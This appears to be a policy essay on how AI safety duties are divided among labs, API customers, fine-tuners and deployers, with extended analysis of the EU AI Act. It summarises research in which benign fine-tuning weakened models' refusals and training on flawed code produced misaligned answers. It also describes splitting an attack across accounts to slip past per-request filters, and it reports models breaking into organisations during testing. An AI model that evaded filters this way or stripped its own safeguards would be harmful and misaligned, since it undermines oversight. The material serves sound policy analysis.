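OpenAI used to know more about its customers' products. Until October 2022, developers who submitted an application for review had to wait for OpenAI's approval, and until November they had to register their applications. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, according to its policy changelog. Reviewing every travel assistant would now be slow and expensive, and customers might not want to show their plans to a company that may compete with them. But through monitoring OpenAI sees only what passes through the model, whereas a pharmacy could also have stated on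 an application form that it intended to give the answers to parents.

A lab may see even less of how its model is used when another company resells it. Anthropic's usage policy covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the terms that Anthropic and the reseller Carahsoft published for Carahsoft's customers bind them to the same policy. In 2024, customers using Claude through Google's Vertex platform also had a direct contract with Anthropic (2024). But if the cloud provider keeps the usage logs and shares none of them, Anthropic has to rely on the provider to notice abuse or pass on complaints.

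Since November, any intermediary that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed OpenAI's approval. A firm that only builds a feature on a model doesn't need approval. The distinction makes sense, because an intermediary may give thousands of unknown companies access to the API through one account.

Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, negotiate agreements under which the lab keeps no record of their requests. These agreements protect patients and account holders. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but the lab can't review past requests. If a criminal splits an attack into 20 harmless-looking questions and spreads them over two weeks and three accounts, a filter that checks each question separately may pass all 20. An investigator with the records could connect them. Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, but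 it would struggle to enforce that rule without records.

Even a lab that keeps records may not be allowed to use them to improve its models. Anthropic is not allowed to train models on commercial customers' inputs and outputs. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let it use them to prevent abuse, but not to improve its services unless the customer agreed. If a new kind of mistake shows up in the pharmacy's logs, the lab may have to recreate it with its own examples before it can train the next model to avoid it.

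### When harmless training data weakens a safeguard

Hosted fine-tuning, where the lab trains and runs a customer's variant of its model, divides the work between two companies that each lack knowledge the other has. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant for which lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. They knew far more law than the lab, which was better placed to know how further training affects a model's refusals.

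Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence of the danger in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a company might use to make a model more helpful. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate how harmful each reply was, from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of replies that got the worst score.

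After training on one of these collections, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from about 18 to 105 of the 330 requests. Meta's small Llama 2 chat model went from 0.3% to 16.1%. Nobody had trained either model to be harmful in this part of the study. Further training on ordinary helpful answers probably overwrote part of what the models had learned earlier about refusing requests.

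In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost no such answers. The effect almost disappeared when the training tasks requested the same flawed code for a computer security class.

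Flawed code can be harmful training data, and a company could upload some without knowing. A software firm might train a model on ten years of its own programs, including mistakes that nobody ever found. Those programs would contain far more good code than the experiment's dataset, so the effect might be weaker or absent. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and GPT-4o are also old by now, so a customer in December 2026 cannot use their results to estimate how often a current model would fail, but the results do establish that reading the training data is not a sufficient check.

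The pharmacy would not have discovered the damage by reading every line of a harmless training set. Testing the variant on dose questions might have made things worse, because the variant would probably have done better than the original and given the pharmacy more confidence. To discover the damage, the pharmacy would have had to ask both models for things no honest customer wants, such as instructions for poisoning someone, and compare the variant's refusals with the original's.

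That test might break the labs' rules. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits instructing a model to produce harmful outputs to get round its safeguards, unless the customer has permission. OpenAI elsewhere allows customers to evaluate its models, so it may not object to a company checking its own variant, but a careful lawyer would want written confirmation before anyone sent 330 harmful requests from the pharmacy's account.

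The lab can run the test much more easily. It has the original model, the variant, a set of harmful requests and staff who know how to judge the replies. Version 2 of Anthropic's RSP committed the company to make this kind of check. Filtering the uploaded data is still worthwhile, since it catches customers who upload something openly dangerous, but it would miss the data in Qi and colleagues' experiment. (People who remove safeguards on purpose from published weights raise a different problem, because no lab stands between them and the result.)

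Since 2023, neither a lab that sells fine-tuning nor a bank with its own AI researchers has had much excuse for not expecting this kind of failure. But a clinic that employs one programmer might reasonably assume that a model it bought with safeguards would keep them after the clinic trained it on appointment notes.

### Who has the information, and who can act on it?

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance for developers from the University of California, Berkeley, offers a principle for dividing these duties. It advises an organisation to take on a risk-management task if it has, or could develop, enough information or ability to act constructively, or if it has substantially more information or ability than others in the chain.

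Two companies can have the same duty, because a company can qualify in either way. A pharmacy that knows enough to act still has the duty, even though the lab knows more. The words about developing an ability also matter, because without them a lab could escape a duty by never building the test it would need.

On this principle, the labs are right to pass on a lot of responsibility. Only the pharmacy knows that parents will read the answers, employs pharmacists, and has to know the rules of its trade wherever it operates. A lab that tried to supervise the advice would need experts in medicine, tax, housing and every other field its customers work in. Its filters would also be imprecise, because it can't tell whether a question about a fatal dose comes from a toxicologist or from someone in despair, while a hospital knows which of its staff are logged in.

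Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that the machine isn't their lawyer or doctor. That argument has some merit, but it is stronger for a chatbot with a lab's name on it than for one with a pharmacy's logo.

The principle fits some of the labs' terms better than others.

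| Task | Who has the information | Who can act | What the terms provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a professional check advice | Customer | Customer | Customer must do it, in different ways at each lab |
| Find out whether users are children | Mostly the customer | Customer | Customer must keep to the lab's age rules |
| Test whether fine-tuning weakened refusals | Lab knows the model; customer knows the data | Lab; customer with permission | Customer must evaluate outputs, but may not be free to run this test |
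| Spot one person abusing several products | Lab, if it keeps records | Lab | Lab may investigate and suspend |
| Judge how often the model errs in a particular trade | Lab has general tests; customer has its own cases | Both | Customer must evaluate outputs |

The last row depends on how much the lab tells its customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the 2025 index changed many of the questions and added companies, but in some cases a company had stopped disclosing something it used to publish. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

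The subjects companies disclosed least about included what happens after release, such as how people use the models and with what effects. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher for transparency than others, mostly because they disclosed more on downstream matters such as usage policies. An API customer such as a pharmacy can therefore find out what it must not do more easily than how often other pharmacies' apps have gone wrong.

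The labs publish plenty of test results, but customers may struggle to use them. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. If a model scores 95% on a medical exam, the pharmacy can't tell whether the score reflects medical knowledge or exam questions in the training data. The pharmacy's own evaluation can also go out of date, because OpenAI may update its services while the app is running. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised customers notice only if an update materially reduced what the service could do, but a model can become more capable overall and still get worse at children's doses.

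IBM scored 95 in the same index, so a company can disclose far more than the leading labs do and stay in business. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers can get information when a supplier depends on them. The index measures public disclosure, and a large bank may learn more in private. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement entitled customers to a confidential copy of its security audits once a year. Those audits would help a customer judge the safety of its data, but not the safety of the model's advice.

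Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between developers, the companies that build systems on their models, and deployers, and that requiring disclosure does not solve the problem of divided responsibility. EU law already requires developers to give some information to companies that build on their models. Even so, a clinic could receive 200 pages of test results and have nobody who can interpret them.

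Customers' abilities vary much more than the standard terms do. A hospital group has pharmacists, lawyers and money to negotiate, while a two-person company usually clicks "I agree" to the same 12-month limit and the same duty to evaluate outputs. Under Barrett and colleagues' principle, the lab should do more of the checking for the smaller firm. It could start by asking new customers what they are building, as OpenAI did until 2022, and testing the riskiest products itself.

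## How does the EU AI Act divide duties among developers, system builders and deployers?

A lab can largely choose the terms it offers API customers, but the EU AI Act also gives each company duties that a contract generally cannot remove. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that put models or systems on the EU market, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. If a hospital in Lyon used software from an Indian firm that ran on an American lab's model, the Act would cover all three.

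### Models, systems and the people who use them

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds the other components people need to use it, such as a user interface. For example, a lab's chat app is a system that includes a model, in the form of its weights.

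The Act calls a general-purpose model a *GPAI model*. The European Commission generally treats a model as GPAI if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The *provider* is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can place a model on the market through an API, a download or an app. Internal use can also count as placing it on the market if it affects people's rights, so a bank that trained its own GPAI model and used it only to decide on loans could be a provider.

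Some GPAI models carry *systemic risk*, meaning their advanced capabilities could cause significant harm across the EU market and at scale. The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

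An API customer that sells a product under its own name is normally the provider of an AI system. The travel firm with the booking assistant would be a provider, even though it trained nothing. A lab that runs its own chat app is the provider of both the model and the system.

A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a "personal non-professional activity", according to the definition quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. The father who asked the pharmacy's app about his daughter's dose was therefore not a deployer, but a clinic that used the same app to advise patients would be.

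The EU AI Act has no role called "fine-tuner", although *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group. Under the Act, fine-tuners may be providers, deployers or neither, depending on what they change and what they do with the result.

| Role | Example | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a GPAI model | Developer of a modest language model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
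| Provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk | Frontier lab | The same, plus risk assessment, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Firm selling software that screens job applicants | Risk management, accuracy, instructions for use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Employer using that software | Following instructions, human oversight, monitoring | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
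| Private individual | Father using a pharmacy's app at home | None as a deployer | Not applicable |

### What the developer owes its customers

The European Commission's official text of *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that intend to build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

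The provider's documentation for the authorities must include the results of its evaluations. Its documentation for customers must enable them to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal duties. The Commission's outline of the customer documentation includes intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but not test results. A provider could hardly explain a model's limitations without drawing on some tests, but a customer has no clear right to the particular result it needs. The provider can also protect its trade secrets.

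Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, so it can't limit the assessment to its own app. In addition, it must track and report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it. An ordinary mistake in a customer's product will usually fall outside Article 55, however, because it is not a systemic risk.

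### What system providers and deployers have to do

Most of the Act's rules on systems apply only to *high-risk* ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, including employment and education. The booking assistant meets neither condition, so the travel firm mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

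The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life and make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the provider must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It must design the system so that people can supervise it, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

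A general chatbot is harder to classify because people can use it for almost anything. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This could matter for OpenAI, which disclaims diagnosis and treatment in its terms but also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare.

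Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that they must manage data quality, monitor the system, and warn others and suspend use if a risk appears. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

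Many deployers overlook these duties. Drawing on its author's work with such companies, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". But even a vendor that writes good instructions can't choose which of the customer's staff will read them.

### What the open-source exemption covers

A provider that releases a GPAI model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint an EU representative either. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training content.

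To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission adds that the provider may not charge for this. A lab that offers its weights for download but forbids commercial use would probably not qualify.

The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open models support research and innovation and are already transparent. The transparency argument is only partly convincing, because a software firm can't learn which medical questions a downloaded model gets wrong by examining its billions of parameters. The firm has to test the model itself or rely on published results, if there are any.

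The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk. According to the official explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, a model's transparency and open-source licence are then not enough to excuse its provider. This makes sense because openness can replace some documentation but does not make a dangerous capability safer, since someone using the model to attack a power grid could read the public documentation too. The duties in Article 55 therefore apply to every model with systemic risk, including those anyone can download.

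The Act also generally exempts open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. A volunteer group that released a free tool for sorting emergency patients could therefore have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short and open to many readings. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under Article 53, only formal European standards create a presumption of conformity, although Gardhouse and colleagues use that term for the Code too. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

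The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must always consider four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition.

Under the chapter, developers must test a model as others might use it, for instance as an agent that can run software and work towards a goal over many steps. After release, they must collect information from incidents and users. They must also decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable or may soon become so, they must restrict the model or hold it back.

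Developers of open-weight models have no general exemption. The Code's 2025 text requires a developer to consider its release strategy when choosing safeguards, and to make those safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. An open-weight developer can't rely on filters on its own servers, so it would need other measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

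The Code does treat open weights differently in its rules on theft. A developer has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them. It is also exempt from this commitment if the model is less capable than one that people can already download. This exemption shifts over time, like the baselines that labs use for marginal risk, because each stronger open-weight release exempts more models.

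The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, although its framework covers open releases in more detail than other labs' do. Chinese labs now make the best open-weight models, but none were on the list, so the Code's guidance on published weights did not bind the developers for whom it matters most.

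### A patient sent home

Suppose that in 2029, when all the duties described above apply, a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it through an API. A software firm uses the model to build a triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, and sells the tool under its own name. A 58-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with nausea and a sore jaw, which can be signs of a heart attack. The tool rates her case as not urgent, and the hospital sends her home. She has a heart attack that night.

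The lab is the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk. It may have breached Article 53 if it knew that the model often missed unusual symptoms and left this out of the documentation it gave the firm. If the documentation was adequate, the lab probably breached no duty, because neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a GPAI model to be medically accurate. The lab may still have to report the heart attack to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it learns that its model was involved in serious harm, so the case could appear in its incident records even if it did nothing wrong.

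The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, since emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Say the firm tested the tool on 2,000 past cases and it got 1,900 right, or 95%. The cases included 100 heart attacks with unusual symptoms, and the tool recognised only 60 of them. If the firm declared only the 95% figure, an authority might conclude that it had left out a relevant measure of accuracy and failed to manage a known risk, even though the figure was true. The firm would have a poor defence if it said it had never checked those 100 cases separately, because managing risk includes finding such weaknesses.

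The hospital is the deployer. If the instructions required a nurse to check every patient the tool rated not urgent, and the hospital gave that task to a receptionist, it probably breached its duties to follow the instructions and to assign competent people. It may also have breached its duty to respond to risks if the tool had misjudged several similar patients that month and the hospital kept using it without telling the firm.

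A nurse who accepted the tool's rating would not be a separate deployer, because the hospital has authority over the tool's use. Professional rules would still apply to the nurse. The patient has no duties under the Act.

Everyone may also have complied with the Act. The lab might have disclosed the weakness, the firm might have declared the 60% and told hospitals to check such patients, and a trained nurse might have examined the woman and agreed with the tool. The Act requires preparation, information and supervision, but a patient can still be harmed when everyone has done all three properly. Liability law would determine whether anyone owes her compensation.

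The Act would protect the patient less if she had described her symptoms to a general chatbot and decided to stay at home. No hospital would have supervised the chatbot's answer, and she would not count as a deployer. The chatbot's provider would have high-risk duties only if its instructions, contracts and other materials made the chatbot a high-risk system.

If the hospital had sent her home in December 2026, the Act's duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems would not yet have applied. The lab would already have had duties under Articles 53 and 55, unless it had put its model on the market before August 2025. The firm and the hospital would have had to answer mostly under other laws, such as those on medical devices and negligence.

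### Enforcement so far

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool may belong to both groups, so its maker would be wise to plan for the earlier date. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write technical standards that companies can follow, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

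The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure is the limit, so a lab with annual sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

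The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations that summer. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November, it was asking for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

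The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies could argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. OpenAI's argument looks fairly strong, since its model was unreleased. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. No customer or deployer was involved, so the first big case won't test how the Act divides duties between companies.

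National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Member states had to notify the Commission of their single point of contact by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai.

### Can the companies downstream get what they need?

The software firm in the example has to prove that its tool is accurate and safe, but it did not train the model and can't inspect how the lab trained it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, because the labs still have more expertise and money. They note that software companies in the US have sometimes shifted the work of managing risk onto users who had little practical control. The firm may also be too small to negotiate. If the lab refuses to share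 its results on heart attacks, the firm can change supplier or run its own tests, but both cost money.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains may also be more complex than the Act's list of roles. The triage tool might reach the lab's model through a cloud provider, use another company's speech recognition and take blood-pressure readings from a third company's records system. If it misjudges a patient because a reading arrived late, the lab's documentation will be of little help.

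The main reply is that the law gives small firms things they could not have negotiated for themselves. A two-person company is entitled to the same basic documentation as a hospital group. Under Article 25, suppliers to a high-risk system, including the lab, must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Gardhouse and colleagues also acknowledge that the lab can't foresee risks that arise only when someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting.

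This reply justifies leaving duties with the firm and the hospital, but it doesn't show that they will get enough information to carry them out. That depends largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets "a good understanding" and whether it checks the labs' claims. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, warned in November that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

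The AI Office has opened a channel for downstream companies to report providers of general-purpose AI models. A firm whose only product runs on one lab's API may hesitate to report that lab, but the AI Office can also demand the lab's documentation without a complaint.

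## When does a company that changes a model take over its developer's EU duties?

A company that retrains a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new model under the EU AI Act, and it then takes on duties like the developer's. The Act doesn't specify how much retraining that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come closest to answering this. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

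### The one-third test

The Commission considers a fine-tuner, which it calls a "downstream modifier", to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

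If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, it uses a fallback figure. The figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The fallback can be much stricter than the rule it replaces. A fine-tuner that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the model above is well below the true threshold. But if the developer keeps its compute figure secret and the fine-tuner can't work it out, the fine-tuner is over the fallback and becomes a provider. The gap is wider for a model just below the systemic-risk level. If the developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, the true threshold is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback.

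The threshold is also inexact, because the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. A fine-tuner whose honest estimate is 28% of the original model's computing could have used 36%.

### How much training is a third?

For many large language models, training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A company that fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Even the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 55,000 times higher. Reaching it would take about 5.6 trillion tokens, while one of the small models in the Commission's annex was trained on only 3.3 trillion in total.

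If the fine-tuner trains the same parameters as the developer did, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, and only the number of training tokens matters. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuner becomes a provider at about 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more computing on a larger model. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, people who fine-tune large models would have become providers after far fewer tokens than people who fine-tune small ones.

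The amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is, though. Qi and colleagues found that light fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's refusals, and such fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing used in the original training. Giving a model new tools or a new system prompt can also make it more dangerous, and requires no training.

The general test might still cover someone who removes safeguards, since that could significantly change a model's systemic risk. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that computing is not the only criterion for a significant change. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and its only example is passing the one-third threshold. In practice, a fine-tuner who removes safeguards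 will rarely become a provider.

The developer may have to deal with that risk instead. The Commission thinks a fine-tuner that passes the threshold on a systemic-risk model should take on safety duties because the developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk. By the same reasoning, developers should plan for small changes they can foresee, such as attempts to train away a model's refusals. The Commission doesn't draw this conclusion itself, but the conclusion fits the Code of Practice, under which developers have to make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning.

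### What the new provider owes

Suppose a firm takes a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and spends another 8 × 10^22, or 40%, teaching it Finnish. The firm is now a provider, but most of its duties cover only what it added. It has to document its changes, have a copyright policy for the Finnish texts and publish a summary of them. It doesn't have to reconstruct how the developer trained the original. If the firm is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. (It can avoid the documentation and the representative if it releases the result under a free and open-source licence.)

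The duties are heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission explains how a provider's duties are limited to its modification for documentation, copyright and training data, but not how that limit would work for these safety duties. The limit would be hard to apply to them, since nobody can test the Finnish training for dangerous answers separately from the model it changed.

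A company that modifies a model only for its own use generally doesn't become a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, lists three exceptions: the internal process is essential to a service for others, the process affects people's rights, or the model carries systemic risk. For example, a bank could modify a model to sort its internal post and gradually come to depend on it for answering customers. At some point the bank would become a provider, perhaps without noticing.

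### When the developer makes the change

The one-third test never applies to the original developer. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run and to include anything the developer or its contractors do to the model afterwards. A lab could use more computing power on later training than on the original run and still have one model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, the Commission made this explicit only in the final version.

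The developer's own duties as a provider continue throughout the model's life, which limits what it gains from this. But it may gain some time, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to a model's whole life. A lab that keeps updating an old model instead of training a new one therefore seems to keep the later deadline.

With hosted fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the customer or the lab is modifying the model. The Commission decides case by case and says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which points to the lab. If the Commission treats the lab as the modifier, the customer's variant is part of the lifecycle of the lab's own model, and the lab's duties extend to it. That would be sensible, since the lab is better placed to test the variant.

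### When the developer stays out of the EU

A company can also become the provider of a model it hasn't changed. Say an American lab supplies a model to a Korean firm, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission considers the lab to be the model's provider in the EU, even if the lab has never dealt with a European customer.

The lab can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distributing the model there, using it there and building it into systems meant for the EU market. If the Korean firm sells its app in Spain anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider.

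The firm would then have broader duties than the one that taught a model Finnish, because it made no modification that could limit them. It would presumably have to document the whole model, including training data it has never seen. An open-source licence probably wouldn't help, since the Commission doesn't regard a licence as free and open-source if it restricts use in this way. Few firms could meet these duties without the lab's help, so the rule mainly discourages firms from bringing such a model into the EU.

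### High-risk systems follow a different rule

Article 25, as summarised in datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives a company a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This applies however much computing the company uses. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

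Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed any weights, because it gave the system a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. Another company could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to retrain a systemic-risk model to write advertisements without taking on the duties of either a model provider or a high-risk system provider.

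A change of purpose isn't always so clear. If a company gives all its staff a general assistant, HR staff may use it to summarise CVs while still ranking the candidates themselves. Schnurr thinks the law is uncertain here, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the *conformity assessment*, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the software to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. The answer is less clear if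 the department only lowers the shortlist cut-off, using a setting the vendor supplied, although that can also change who gets an interview.

The more changes a vendor covers in its original assessment, the fewer of its customers' changes will count as substantial. A vendor that assesses its product narrowly saves itself work but leaves customers to do new assessments later.

The original provider has to give the new one information, technical access and other assistance, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A lab could put that restriction in its terms, leaving the recruiting company with a high-risk provider's duties but a weaker claim to the lab's help. Suppliers also have a separate duty to agree in writing on the help they will give, and that duty has no such exception. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a lab that used the exception would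 still have to help under this separate duty.

### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The Commission's main reason is to support innovation by letting companies build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden". In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson pointed out that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. A low threshold would therefore have affected many firms that only adapt other companies' models. The Commission also relies on EU product law, which may treat a product as new after an important change or overhaul, but not after every repair.

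The Commission also has practical reasons for using computing. A company can estimate how much it will use before training starts, while listing everything a general-purpose model must be able to do isn't feasible. The Commission admits that computing is "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities. It expects few fine-tuners to pass the threshold at present, and describes the test as primarily forward-looking because companies may use more computing on modifications in future.

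These are good reasons to spare a clinic from writing a general-purpose provider's documentation, but weaker reasons to ignore a small change that makes a dangerous model more dangerous. The Commission says it expects a model to change significantly when the modification uses a third of the original computing, but it offers no evidence for setting the threshold at a third rather than a tenth.

Orrick criticises the guidelines for not settling who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Fine-tuning a model on new data can change its biases and risks, but perhaps nobody has to update its documentation. Orrick infers that the duty to update it stays with the original developer. That is doubtful when someone unconnected to the developer made the change, because the Commission counts development as part of the original model's lifecycle only when it is done by the developer or on its behalf.

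Orrick thinks that, as an exception, a company could become the provider if it sells the modified model under its own name. This would bring the rule for models closer to Article 25. But a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed. A company that gives a new name to a lightly fine-tuned model has hardly developed it, and the Commission's "exceptional circumstances" would mean little if a new name were enough.

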